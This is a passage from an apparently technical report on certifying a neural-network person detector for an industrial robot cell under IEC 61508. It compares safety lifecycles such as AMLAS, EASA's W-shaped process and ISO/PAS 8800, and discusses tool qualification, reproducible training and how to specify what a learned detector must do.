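SAFEXPLAIN tried its methods on railway, automotive and space cases. *Alignment and complementarity between AI-FSM and ASPICE MLE* (2025) compares AI-FSM, as used in the railway demonstration, with the machine-learning processes in Automotive SPICE, a scheme for assessing how car suppliers develop software. The two lifecycles were strongly compatible, but matching their processes was not enough, and the comparison would also have to cover individual practices and the content of documents. The same caution applies to Annex D, which also matches phases by name.

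In the space case, a network estimates a satellite's position and orientation from camera images as a spacecraft approaches it. *SAFEXPLAIN*, an account by AIKO, the company that led the case, describes a live demonstration with sensor noise, delayed frames and deliberate disturbances to the model. The diagnostics detected every anomaly the engineers introduced. This is a good result for the monitoring software, but it provides little evidence about the lifecycle, because engineers could have built the same monitors without AI-FSM.

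The robot cell is also a harder case than SAFEXPLAIN's core demonstration because it relies on the network alone to detect whether a person is present. In the demonstration, the AI influences the decision but doesn't determine it alone, according to insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025). CORDIS reports that the project did design architectures for networks that carry out the safety function themselves. The core demonstration doesn't test any of these architectures.

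The progress report also says that "relevant entities in the domain" had assessed the lifecycle positively by March 2024, but it doesn't identify them or give their reasons. Approval from exida, a well-known functional safety firm, would not be independent, because exida Development was a project partner. CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI*, the project's publication list, names Carlo Donzella as a co-author of the 2024 paper on AI-FSM, and HiPEAC's *Making certifiable AI a reality for critical systems* (2025) introduces him as exida Development's chief executive. It is an open question whether a developer's assessor will accept AI-FSM, so the developer should ask before adopting it. The developer should also check AI-FSM's licence, which is a Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use, because a company that sells detectors may need separate permission.

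### Building the safety argument stage by stage

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, starts from the safety case. It has six stages, and developers can return to an earlier one whenever a later one reveals a problem.

1. **Scoping.** The developers describe the system, its environment and the role of the learned component, and record which system safety requirements the component must meet.
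2. **Safety requirements.** They turn these into requirements on the model's performance and robustness, and document a check that the new requirements reflect the original ones.
3. **Data management.** They write and justify data requirements, then produce separate data for development, internal testing and verification, with a log of how they obtained it and the results of checking it.
4. **Model learning.** They produce the model, a log of development decisions and the internal test results.
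5. **Model verification.** They test the model with data that the development team has not seen, and keep the results and a verification log.
6. **Model deployment.** They integrate the model into the system, test it in operational scenarios, and record the test results and any erroneous behaviour.

At each stage, the team also writes an argument using a template from AMLAS. These arguments are AMLAS's main addition to the V-model. A data log under the V-model would show that the team collected the images. In AMLAS, the log supports a stated claim, such as that the images are sufficient for the requirement to detect a kneeling person, and an assessor can challenge that claim directly.

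The next table compares Annex D and AMLAS for the robot-cell detector. "None" marks an IEC 61508 phase that has no counterpart, and the entries in the second column are examples.

| IEC 61508 phase | Work on the robot cell | ISO/IEC 5338 process in Annex D | AMLAS stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard and risk analysis | Establish how the robot could injure someone | Risk management only | None; AMLAS starts from the result |
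| Safety requirements allocation | Give the detector 0.3 s to signal a person | Architecture definition; stakeholder needs; system requirements | 1, for the learned component |
| Software safety requirements specification | State what the model must detect and how reliably | Stakeholder needs; system analysis | 2 |
| Software design and development | Collect images; train and test the model | Knowledge acquisition; AI data engineering; implementation | 3, 4 and 5 |
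| Hardware and software integration | Run the model on the cell's computer | Integration | 6 |
| Overall safety validation | Send people into the finished cell | Validation | 6, in part |
| Other risk reduction measures | Fence off a blind corner | **None** | **None** |
| Installation and commissioning | Mount and align the camera | Transition | **None** |
| Operation, maintenance and repair | Clean the lens; record missed detections | Operation; maintenance | **None** |
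| Modification and retrofit | Retrain after a change of work clothes | Maintenance | **None**; developers repeat earlier stages |
| Decommissioning | Take the detector out of service | Disposal | **None** |

AMLAS describes model development in much more detail than Annex D, but it covers less of the machine's lifecycle. Its most serious omission is hazard analysis. If the developers overlook a hazard, they can complete all six stages correctly without finding it, because each stage checks its output against requirements that don't cover it. The gap at modification is easier to fill. AMLAS lets a team go back and retrain, while IEC 61508 also requires an authorised change request and an impact analysis. A project can add both documents without altering the AMLAS stages.

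The best-known complete application of AMLAS is the safety case that Borg and colleagues published in 2023 for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that uses a camera, a radar and a neural network to detect pedestrians. SMIRK's purpose is close to the robot cell's. Borg and colleagues concluded that the learned component was safe within a deliberately narrow, simulated operating domain. Their work shows that a team can produce the whole set of AMLAS documents for a person detector, but not how an IEC 61508 assessor would receive them or whether the safety result would hold with real cameras and clothing.

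### Verifying the model before and after conversion

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a W-shaped process, which it calls learning assurance. In the first V of the W, developers plan the work, define the requirements and architecture, and then manage the data. They then choose the network structure and training method, train the model, and verify the trained model.

The second V begins with implementation, in which the developers convert the trained model for the aircraft's computer. They then verify the converted model, integrate it with the rest of the system, and test the system against its requirements. The data and learning work also need an independent review. The documents follow these steps: a plan for learning assurance, the requirements, descriptions of the data and the model, training records, and two sets of verification results, one for the trained model and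 one for the converted model.

The separate test results for the trained and converted models are the process's most useful addition. Rounding the weights during conversion can make a detector miss a person, as in the example where the score fell from 0.51 to 0.49. Developers miss such errors if they test only the trained model, and if they test only the converted model, they can detect the errors but can't easily tell whether training or conversion caused them.

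EASA developed the W-shaped process in 2020 with the Swiss company Daedalean, using a camera system that guides aircraft to a runway as an example. The project produced a method and an analysis of how it might apply, but no approval for the product. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports that the general process is undisputed but its details have been criticized, because developers can verify some of EASA's objectives only by experiment and others not at all. The objective to bound the model's error on unseen inputs is likely to be difficult, since the known mathematical bounds for large networks are usually too loose to be useful. A joint working group from the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is developing a rival process, the Machine Learning Development Lifecycle, which puts more emphasis on managing data throughout development.

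The W-shaped lifecycle is worth copying for the robot cell, even without EASA's aviation objectives, which a machine builder has no obligation to meet. Testing the converted model against the same images takes little effort compared with recording them.

### Starting from an incomplete specification

In a V-model, developers finish the specification before they design the software. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues consider this infeasible for a person detector. Their system stops a robot arm when it detects a person and lets the arm continue when it detects a driverless vehicle, which is nearly the same task as the robot-cell detector's. They follow the machine-learning safety lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, because they found no comparably detailed method for machinery.

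The lifecycle is a loop in which the developers define safety requirements, specify and collect data, choose and design the model, evaluate its performance, and find ways to mitigate its weaknesses. They repeat these steps until they have enough evidence for a safety assurance argument, and then judge how much confidence the argument deserves. An outer loop continues after deployment, when operation may reveal new weaknesses. The outputs include the safety requirements, a description of the operating domain, a data specification, evaluation results, mitigation measures and the assurance argument, and each pass can change any of them.

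Kurzidem and colleagues started from one fixed goal for the whole system, that a forceful collision between the arm and a person must be improbable. They allocated parts of this goal to the learned component, but held that nobody could derive definitive performance requirements for the model at the outset. They refined the requirements as they learned more about the problem.

IEC 61508 allows more iteration than the V diagram suggests. According to TR 5469, both IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC 5338 let developers repeat phases if they account for the effects on every other phase. The robot-cell team could therefore repeat the cycle ten times, provided that the requirements, data description, model and tests are consistent with one another at the end of the last pass.

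A team risks adjusting its requirement to fit the result. Suppose the developers want the network to miss at most one person in 10,000 test images and it misses five. They can legitimately reduce the risk by collecting better data, mounting a second camera or slowing the robot. Changing the requirement to five would let the network pass without making anyone safer. A good safety plan would keep the system-level requirement fixed and require the same approval for relaxing a model requirement as for a design change.

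Developers also don't have to repeat the lifecycle for the conventional code. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains, in a case study on estimating battery charge, that ISO/PAS 8800 divides an AI system into components, and that developers handle a conventional pre-processing component under ISO 26262 even when it is inside the AI system. In the robot cell, the code that scales each camera frame could go through an ordinary V lifecycle once, while the learned model goes through several rounds of training.

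*Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) describes how safe.trAIn, a German project on driverless trains, tries to connect the different kinds of lifecycle. Systems engineering and machine learning both feed into a six-stage safety engineering lifecycle, which runs from safety goals through the safety concept to the safety case and its independent assessment. Adapting the safety case automatically when the data or the operating domain changes was still an open problem. It was also unclear what the safety case had to prove, because the railways had no standard for assessing machine learning.

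Railway developers will have to look beyond the draft amendment to EN 50716 for a safety lifecycle for learned components. According to the text in *Railway Applications*, building the model and designing the algorithm that trains it are conventional software engineering, and developers would follow the standard's normal requirements for both if the function has a safety integrity level. The draft calls for additional techniques to assure the training process and the trained software, but it specifies no phases or documents for them.

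### A combination for the robot cell

The robot-cell team should probably keep the IEC 61508 phases as its framework, because SC 2 is a claim under that standard and because the phases cover the fence, the camera's installation and later retraining, which AMLAS does not. Within software design and development, where Annex D gives only the names of three processes, the team can follow AMLAS and give the assessor the resulting arguments and evidence. It should then add EASA's second verification, on the computer that will run the model.

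AI-FSM would suit a company that already has conventional safety procedures and wants its AI work in the same format, once the company has settled the licence and its assessor agrees. The Fraunhofer loop would suit a team that has little idea yet of what its detector can achieve. That team could run a few rounds as a feasibility study before writing the final specification, but it would still have to document the decisions and data it carries over into the product.

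### Completed phases and correct behaviour

A team can complete every phase of a lifecycle and still deliver a detector that misses people. Suppose nobody thinks of a technician kneeling behind the robot's base. The data specification then leaves out kneeling, the engineers collect exactly the images it lists, and the model passes a test set with no kneeling figures. Every document is complete and consistent with the others. Critics conclude that following a lifecycle shows that the team was diligent, but not that the detector behaves correctly.

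Current certification practice gives them some support. In August, TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the management processes of a research and development centre at the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng. TÜV Rheinland reasonably presents it as proof that developers can apply the specification in practice, but a buyer cannot use it to judge how often a particular network fails. Radlak and colleagues also left performance and pass/fail criteria out of their scope.

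Braband and Schäbe (2020) take the criticism further in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that the standards' requirements reduce systematic errors in ordinary software to an acceptable level. For a learned model, they would base the assessment mainly on analysing the model itself as a mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour. Its behaviour is probabilistic because the images the camera will deliver are uncertain, even though the network's weights are fixed.

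Their example is a very simple model, however, far from a network with millions of weights, and TR 5469, which adopts the same steps, warns that more flexible models are harder to analyse. The draft of EN 50716 says that nobody can see or analyse the structure of trained software, so testers don't know what coverage their tests achieve and can't make up for this with static analysis, which examines a program without running it. The draft lists this among four problems that existing methods, and those under development, may not be able to solve. Direct analysis therefore can't replace the lifecycle for the robot cell, even if the critics are right about what the lifecycle proves.

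Proponents can reply that their lifecycles do require evidence about behaviour. AMLAS has a stage for verification results, and Kurzidem and colleagues count measurements and safety-related properties of the model, such as robustness, as evidence. They add qualitative arguments because testing yields limited data that people can interpret in different ways. BSI's worked example of ISO/PAS 8800, for a network that detects traffic signs, uses the development documents as evidence in a safety assurance argument.

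Records of the development process are also part of the evidence for correct behaviour, because they help show how far a measurement can be trusted. If the robot-cell network misses one person in 10,000 test images, that figure is weak evidence when the test images come from the same recordings as the training images. The assessor can discover this overlap from a data log, but not from the weights or the score.

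This reply works for a lifecycle in which a bad measurement stops the release, but not for a certificate that covers only management processes. It also requires a justified limit to measure against, and none of these proposals supplies one for a person detector at PL d. The robot-cell team has to set that limit itself before it sees the test results.

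## Sorting the pipeline into software, tools and data

The robot-cell project will produce C++ source code, training scripts, labelled images and a file of weights, and it will depend on many programs that other companies wrote. IEC 61508-3 sets different requirements for each kind of item. Software that runs as part of the safety function needs the full lifecycle. Programs that developers use only during development, such as compilers, count as offline support tools and need evidence that they work as documented. Data that adapts a finished product to one site can follow a shortened lifecycle.

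Most items are easy to assign, but the weights are harder. Developers can treat training as a kind of compilation, or the weights as configuration data, only if someone can state what the correct output would be without relying on the pipeline that produced the weights.

### Layers from the application graph to the hardware

TR 5469, in the edition from the Bureau of Indian Standards, divides a machine-learning system into layers of technology elements. The application graph at the top describes how the camera, the network and the stop logic pass data to each other. Below it are the model, the machine-learning framework (such as PyTorch) and the graph compiler, which turns the network into efficient operations for a particular chip. Ordinary compilers, libraries, executable machine code and hardware make up the rest.

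The application graph, the model and their tools need properties specific to AI. Developers can handle the executable machine code and its tools in the conventional way, because code that multiplies two matrices has the same correct answer whether the matrices help to detect people or forklifts. TR 5469 calls such elements "use case independent" and compares a network structure without its weights to a software library.

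However, the list of layers doesn't distinguish between elements used for training and elements used at run time, and IEC 61508-3 depends on that distinction. The same mathematical library may run on the training server, where it is part of a tool, and on the cell's computer, where it is safety software. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)*, a guide for developers and assessors, states that developers must treat any run-time component that a support tool puts into the safety application as a safety-related element.

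Nvidia's graph compiler TensorRT is both a tool and software, because it converts the network before it runs and supplies software that runs the converted network. TR 5469 describes TensorRT as certified. A developer should still check the scope of the certificate, and the 61508 Association lists what to compare: the release number, the hardware and the tools used to build the software.

The items in the robot-cell project can be sorted as follows.

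| Item | Kind | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Code that scales frames, compares scores and sets the output | Safety software | Full lifecycle for SC 2 |
| Mathematical libraries on the cell's computer | Existing safety software | Route 1S, 2S or 3S, and a safety manual |
| Training framework, graph compiler, C++ compiler | Offline support tools | Evidence that each works as documented |
| Script that counts missed people in test images | Offline support tool | Documentation, and an assessment of what it could overlook |
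| Outline of the cell's floor in the camera image | Configuration data | A check against the real floor |
| Images and labels | Input to a tool | Configuration control, at least |
| Weights | Disputed | Depends on the interpretation |

Configuration control means keeping track of which version of each item belongs to which product. For data, TR 5469 extends it to where the data came from, who may change it and how good it is. TR 5469 recommends a process like the one in ISO 26262 for configuring car software.

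### How Annex A rates the techniques

Annex A of TR 5469 comments on the use with AI of each technique in the IEC 61508-3 tables. Its 19 tables have 152 rows. ISO and IEC consider the technique applicable in 104 rows and see limits or difficulties in 45. They reject one technique, and two more, AI fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration, are under review. Some comments are ambiguous, so another reader's count might differ by a few rows.

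| Subject of the tables | Rows | Applicable | Limited or difficult | Rejected or under review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Software architecture | 27 | 24 | 0 | 3 |
| Languages and tools, detailed design, coding standards, modules | 30 | 4 | 26 | 0 |
| Verification and static analysis | 18 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Module testing and dynamic analysis | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
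| Integration, validation, black-box and performance testing | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Modelling and semi-formal notations | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Modification, safety assessment and failure analysis | 19 | 19 | 0 | 0 |

The difficulties are mostly at the bottom of the V-model, where programmers write code and reviewers read it. The comment on all nine rows about coding standards is that the rules suit elements such as C++ libraries but are very difficult to apply to models. For example, one rule limits the use of pointers (variables that hold memory addresses) to help programmers avoid mistakes, but programmers don't write a model's weights by hand.

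A few techniques need a new measure. Module size, for example, is normally measured in lines of code, and Annex A suggests counting a network's nodes, connections or layers instead. Developers can then report a number, but this doesn't make a layer easier to review.

The rejected technique is stateless design, in which a program's output depends only on its current input. ISO and IEC give no reason for rejecting it, and the rejection looks wrong for the robot cell. A network with fixed weights that processes each frame separately keeps no state between frames, so it fits the definition better than most hand-written programs do.

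### What "applicable" means in Annex A

A note limits Annex A to class I elements, which exclude the learned model. A row marked "applicable" may therefore be true of the inference software without settling whether it is true of the model. ISO and IEC comment on models in many of the difficult rows, but the lack of such a comment in the other rows doesn't mean they judged those rows applicable to models.

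Annex A marks worst-case execution time analysis as applicable, and it applies to the whole detector. The network performs the same operations on every frame, so engineers can work out whether the result will arrive within 0.3 s.

Input partition testing has the same mark but is much harder to use. Testers divide the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, then try a few from each. For the light curtain, the groups are no dark scans, one dark scan, and two or more. A tester who tries two dark scans and then five can be confident about seven, because the code makes a single comparison. For the detector, "people kneeling" is a sensible group, but the network may detect one kneeling person and miss the next, because no part of the network corresponds to that group.

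The total also counts some ideas many times. Fourteen rows are about traceability, because IEC 61508-3 lists it for most phases, and 13 of them are among the 104. The modular approach is applicable in the architecture table, limited in the detailed design table, and difficult in five of the six rows that detail it. The share of techniques that apply to the detector, 68%, therefore depends largely on how the standard's tables are laid out.

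### Earlier counts for car software

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), at the University of Waterloo, had already made a similar count for cars in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, which assessed the 75 software techniques in the standard's first edition. They assumed that machine learning would be used only inside individual software units, to which 34 of the techniques apply, and found that about 40% of those 34 did not apply to a trained model. The rule against using one variable name for several purposes, for example, has no counterpart in a neural network. Walk-throughs, in which reviewers go through the code step by step, would need adapting. Black-box techniques still applied, and so did fault injection, because testers can break connections in a network or change its weights at random.

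The share is higher than the 30% of rows that Annex A marks as limited or difficult, but the two figures measure different things because Salay and colleagues asked about the trained model itself, while Annex A also covers the libraries around it and the whole software lifecycle.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, went further with a list of 83 methods. They asked how many verification and testing methods would survive if the developers had no specification, or if nobody could interpret the model. For each integrity level $a$ they calculated a score:

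$$S(a)=\frac{\sum_m C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_m R(m,a)}$$

$C(m)$ is 1 if method $m$ still works under the condition and 0 if it doesn't. $R(m,a)$ is 2 for a highly recommended method, 1 for a recommended one and 0 otherwise. The scores below are averages over the four automotive levels.

| Condition | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable model | 50% | 52% |
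| A specification, but no interpretable model | 26% | 97% |

The person detector has both problems, a combination that Salay and Czarnecki didn't score. But a method that works when both are present must also work when only one is, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods can work for the detector.

The 97% also qualifies Annex A's favourable view of testing. Nearly all test methods work on a model that nobody can interpret if the testers know the right answer for each input, but about half of them can't be used without a specification.

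Salay and Czarnecki conclude that developers should program any requirement they can completely specify, and should consider splitting a component that has several requirements. In the robot cell, conventional code can check that each frame is recent, that the lens isn't covered and that the result arrives on time. The learned model then only has to determine whether the image shows a person inside the cell.

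When a technique doesn't fit, Salay and colleagues suggest achieving its intent another way. The rule about variable names exists to help people find mistakes, so another technique that makes the software clearer could replace it. This gives the robot-cell team a way to justify some omissions under IEC 61508-3. It doesn't help where the team can't achieve the intent at all, as with a review of the weights.

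### The training framework as a support tool

IEC 61508 sorts offline support tools into three classes by the harm a mistake in the tool could do. EL-Sayed (2024), an engineer at the testing company UL Solutions, gives typical examples in a talk titled *IEC 61508*.

- T1 tools produce nothing that contributes to the executable code or its data. A text editor is one example.
- T2 tools help with testing or verification. A static analyser can overlook a fault in the code, but it can't put one there.
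- T3 tools produce output that contributes to the executable code or its data, directly or indirectly. An optimising compiler can introduce a fault into a correct program.

A training framework is a T3 tool by this definition, since it produces the weights. The script that counts missed people is T2. A labelling program is harder to place. If it only records the boxes a person draws, it resembles a text editor, but if it suggests labels, its mistakes can reach the weights.

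For T3 tools, the 61508 Association expects evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. Developers can cite a record of successful use in similar applications, or validate the tool themselves and document the version, the functions tested and the results. They must also work out how the tool could fail and what they will do about it, such as avoiding known bugs or checking the output with a different tool. They have to qualify every new version, and they can't assume that a new version of a complex tool is free of new faults. This is a burden with machine-learning frameworks, which are large and change often.

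A machine-learning pipeline differs from a compiler in how its output is specified. If a line of C++ compares a count with two, the language definition determines what the machine code must do, and a second compiler should produce code that behaves the same way. Testers can therefore detect a compiler fault by comparing the program's behaviour with the language definition, which exists independently of the compiler.

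A training framework has a specification of this kind only for its calculations. At each step, it works out how the error $L$ changes with each weight. A tester can check the result for a weight $w_j$ by moving it a small distance $h$ in both directions and leaving the others alone:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}\approx\frac{L(w_j+h)-L(w_j-h)}{2h}$$

If the framework's value differs by more than the approximation and rounding can explain, the framework has a fault. Testers can also train a simple model, such as a straight line through some points, and compare the result with a hand-calculated solution. Both are good tests for a T3 tool, and the robot-cell team should run them.

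Evidence that the framework calculates correctly does not show that the weights detect people. A fault-free framework will still produce a detector that misses people in dark overalls if the training images contain too few of them. Salay and colleagues describe a trained model as "correct by construction" with respect to its training set, within the limits of the model and the learning algorithm, so they don't accept training as a form of verification.

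Faults in the framework are also hard to notice from the result. Suppose it pairs one image in a hundred with the wrong label. Training still finishes and the detector still works, but it misses a few more people than it should. Salay and colleagues point out that faults in a learned component can only raise its error rate. Nobody knows what the rate would have been without the fault, so the engineers may take the extra misses for ordinary imperfection. To find such problems earlier, they could use a process failure mode and effects analysis, which TR 5469 suggests for training. They would go through each step, ask how it could go wrong and decide how they would notice.

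### Tool requirements in the third edition

The 2010 edition doesn't scale the evidence for T2 and T3 tools to the SIL, which EL-Sayed considers a deficiency. IEC (2026) lists new tool requirements in Annex H among the changes for the third edition. EL-Sayed's talk, given three months before the 2025 draft, describes a stepwise scheme.

Developers first assign each tool an impact class. Class 3 is for tools that can introduce errors into a safety function, class 2 for tools that can fail to detect them, and class 1 for tools whose errors matter little compared with human errors. They then rate how well they would detect a tool error. The best level, TD1, requires checks on the tool's direct input or output. TD2 relies on data derived from them, and TD3 applies if there is no such check. A table combines these ratings with the importance of the safety function, on a scale that appears to follow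 the SIL, and gives the level of confidence the tool needs.

The training framework has impact class 3. A direct check would mean examining the weights, but nobody can tell good weights from bad ones by reading them. Running the trained model on test images uses data derived from the framework's output, which suggests TD2. In its draft of Part 4, IEC (2025) similarly distinguishes direct verification, which depends on no other software tool, from indirect verification, which may depend on one.

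At SIL 2, TD2 leads to confidence level 1 out of 4. An assessor could insist on TD3, objecting that tests on images don't reveal framework faults because the error rate easily masks them. That would raise the confidence level to 2, where several items move from recommended to highly recommended, including an assessment of the tool where it will be used, its usage history and the handling of its known problems. The robot-cell team should plan for level 2, because the extra work is modest and its case for TD2 is weak. It should also check the published Annex H, since the details may have changed.

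Meeting either edition's tool requirements does not verify the weights as software. Qualifying a compiler supports only the translation from source code to machine code, and the developers still have to show that the source code is correct. In training, the images and labels are the closest thing to source code.

### Reproducing a training run

The 61508 Association expects developers to be able to reconstruct any configuration baseline, meaning any fixed set of versions that they reviewed and built on. This is usually straightforward with a compiler, because the same source, compiler and settings give the same program. Repeated training runs usually produce different weights, because many sets of weights can have a similarly low error, as Salay and colleagues note.

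The random starting weights and image order are easy to repeat. The computer generates the random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so engineers who record the seed and reuse it get the same sequence.

Parallel arithmetic is harder to control. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. A graphics processor adds up the results of thousands of parallel calculations, sometimes in the order in which they finish. The differences are tiny at first, but each training step builds on the last, and after many thousands of steps the weights can be clearly different. Engineers can often force a fixed order, which slows training, but a different processor or library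 version may still change the result.

Conversion can add more variation. To store a weight $w$ as an 8-bit number, the converter divides it by a scale $s$ and rounds:

$$q=\mathrm{round}(w/s),\qquad \hat{w}=s\,q$$

With a scale of $s=0.01$, the converter stores a weight of 0.237 as 24, and the device uses 0.24. The rounding is repeatable, but converters often choose the scales for the network's intermediate results from a set of sample images, so different images would give different scales. Some graph compilers also time several versions of an operation on the device and keep the fastest, so two conversions of the same network can differ slightly.

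The converter, however, has an independent reference for correct output, which is the network before conversion. The engineers can run both versions on any unlabelled image and compare the scores. This method works well for the conversion step, although Salay and Czarnecki considered back-to-back tests between a model and its code inapplicable to learned components. Treating the converter as a T3 tool, like a compiler, is sound if the engineers set a tight enough tolerance for scores near the threshold.

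The team can meet the reconstruction requirement for the training step by archiving the weights along with the images, scripts, seeds, settings and tool versions. It can then rebuild the delivered product without retraining. If training is exactly repeatable, an assessor can also rerun it to confirm that the delivered weights came from the declared data. Repeatability is not evidence of correctness, because a repeated run will reproduce the same blind spots.

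Tool validation is also harder because results aren't repeatable between versions. The 61508 Association suggests checking a new compiler by rebuilding an earlier version of the application with it, rerunning the old tests and comparing the results. If a detector trained with a new framework version misses seven people and one trained with the old version missed five, the cause could be a fault in the framework or just a different order of floating-point additions. Engineers could train ten models with each version and compare the two groups, but they might still miss a fault that affects only the detection of kneeling people.

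### The weights as configuration data

Annex G of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gives guidance on shortened lifecycles for data-driven systems, which are general-purpose products that engineers configure with data. The chip manufacturer Analog Devices gives the example of a laser scanner, whose range, resolution and zones must be set for a specific robot cell.

A developer might describe the detector in the same way. The inference software would be the platform, developed in full under IEC 61508-3, and the weights would be the data that adapts it to detect people. The description fits the files quite well, since the same software could load different weights and detect forklifts.

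The developer would benefit considerably, because the 61508 Association currently has no assessment requirements for the clause on configuration by data and refers to the standards of individual industries. The part of the detector that determines whether it recognises a person could then receive less scrutiny than the code that scales the image.

Configuration data deserves lighter treatment because people can check it against something outside the system. If a technician enters the corners of a 6 m by 5 m zone into a scanner, a colleague can compare them with the floor plan, measure the floor and walk around the edge of the zone. A technician can't check a model's weights this way, because a weight of 0.237 doesn't correspond to anything they could measure.

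The developer could reply that engineers also accept fitted numbers as data. A temperature sensor may contain a calibration curve whose coefficients were fitted to measurements. Engineers compare the sensor with a reference thermometer at several temperatures instead of checking each coefficient. The robot-cell team can likewise compare the network's output with the labels on test images, and a person can confirm each label by looking at the image.

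This is the strongest argument for treating the weights as data, but it depends on how the output behaves between the test points. The sensor has one input, and engineers know from physics that its response changes smoothly. If the sensor is accurate at 40 °C and 50 °C, they have good reason to trust it at 45 °C. An image has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and engineers have no comparable knowledge of which untested images lie safely between two tested ones. They know the correct answer only for images that someone has labelled, and have no rule for working out the rest.

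The third edition is unlikely to make this interpretation easier. Annex J, a new annex on data-driven systems in IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3, has separate headings for systems with minimal configurable parameters and systems with comprehensive configurability. A network with millions of weights would surely fall under the second. The annex is informative, so it couldn't exempt the weights from the requirements in the body of the standard.

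IEC 61508-4 includes data in its definition of software, so calling the weights data doesn't exempt them from the software requirements. The robot-cell team should use the configuration route for the floor outline and the camera's mounting height, which a technician can check on site. It should treat the learned model as safety software that itself needs SC 2 and a separate requirements specification.

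## Specifying what a learned person detector must do

The learned model needs its own requirements specification, and critics doubt that anyone can write one. The light curtain's specification could refer to blocked beams and milliseconds. The robot cell's detector must signal whenever a person is inside the marked floor area. This requirement is just as clear to a reader, but no programmer can turn the word "person" into a condition on pixel values.

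### The argument that nobody can specify the detector

The critics' case has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A claim of systematic capability requires developers to verify the software against a specification of what it must do.
2. Developers use a learned model to detect people because nobody can write a complete specification of a person in an image.
3. The training data is not a specification.
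4. Therefore nobody can verify the learned model as the claim requires, and the model cannot have SC 2.

Concern about how to specify neural networks predates modern image networks. Morgan and Austin (1995), in *Safety critical neural networks*, complained that neural networks had no "rigid" specification methods, meaning ones "not open to misinterpretation". Kurd, Kelly and Austin (2007), in *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems*, criticised an earlier neural network lifecycle for requiring a complete specification at the start. They called this highly idealistic, since the main reason to train a network is to discover the right behaviour from limited initial data.

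*Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, by Spanfelner, Richter and other engineers at TÜV SÜD and Bosch, supports premise 1, on verification. It describes a specification as a function $f: I \to O$, which assigns an output to each possible input. Testers can verify a system only on inputs for which the specification defines an output. Engineers can write such a function for anti-lock brakes because the physics of the car is well understood. For systems that interpret their surroundings, they have to rely on assumptions that will sometimes be false, and Spanfelner and colleagues expect this to remain so however good sensors and computers become. In the robot cell, $I$ contains every image the camera could deliver.

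Salay and Czarnecki illustrate premise 2 by trying to define a pedestrian. They write a logical formula under which an object is a pedestrian if it has two legs, a torso, two arms and a head, all connected. The formula is precise, but a program must be able to find a leg before it can apply the formula, and "leg" is as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian". They call this the grounding problem. A technician may appear to the robot cell's overhead camera as a hard hat and two shoulders, with no legs visible.

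A dictionary doesn't help specify what a person detector must detect. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper from a group of mostly French aerospace, rail and car engineers, cites a dictionary definition of "pedestrian" as "a person going on foot", which leaves out wheelchair users. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" leads to "human", and so on, without reaching a term that needs no further definition.

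These examples mix the difficulty of deciding who counts as a person with the difficulty of describing what people look like in an image. Deciding who counts is easy in a factory, because everyone does, including visitors and wheelchair users, and testers will hardly ever disagree about whether someone in front of them is a person. Only the difficulty of describing what people look like matters for premise 2.

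For premise 3, on training data, critics can cite clause 9.2.1 of TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition), where ISO and IEC write that the selection of training data, together with the measure of error, replaces a formal specification of behaviour. Such data contains no individual statements, so nobody can trace a particular aspect of the behaviour to the requirement behind it. They add in the next clause that testers can't isolate the effect of images collected to reduce a particular risk. Salay and colleagues make a similar point about ISO 26262, under which developers are supposed to verify each refinement against its specification. A training set is always incomplete, so it can't serve as that specification.

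The argument is valid only if "specification" means the same thing throughout. IEC 61508-3 calls for requirements that are unambiguous, complete with respect to the safety needs, and usable as a basis for verification and validation. A description of every way a person can appear in an image goes far beyond this, and the replies to the objection all use this difference in some way.

### Specifying a test body instead of a person

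For decades, makers of safety sensors have used test objects instead of defining a person. Under the IEC 61496 series, a light curtain's rated resolution is the diameter of the thinnest opaque cylinder it reliably detects, commonly 14 mm for fingers and 30 mm for hands. Laser scanners are also tested with cylinders, often 70 mm across to represent a leg. One reflects only about 2% of the light, because dark trousers return a weak signal. The requirement consists of a size, a reflectance, an area and a time.

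IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification for sensors that protect people, extends this approach to sensors that the product standards don't fully cover. The manufacturer states the properties of the objects the sensor must detect and the conditions in which it must detect them. The specification grades sensors by performance class. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) refers to clause 5 of the specification as a way to evaluate how often a learned component fails dangerously.

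According to this reply, premise 2 is false because developers don't have to specify a person if they can specify a test object that stands in for one. The reply works for light curtains. Any leg thicker than the test cylinder blocks at least as much light, so a curtain that detects the cylinder will also detect the leg.

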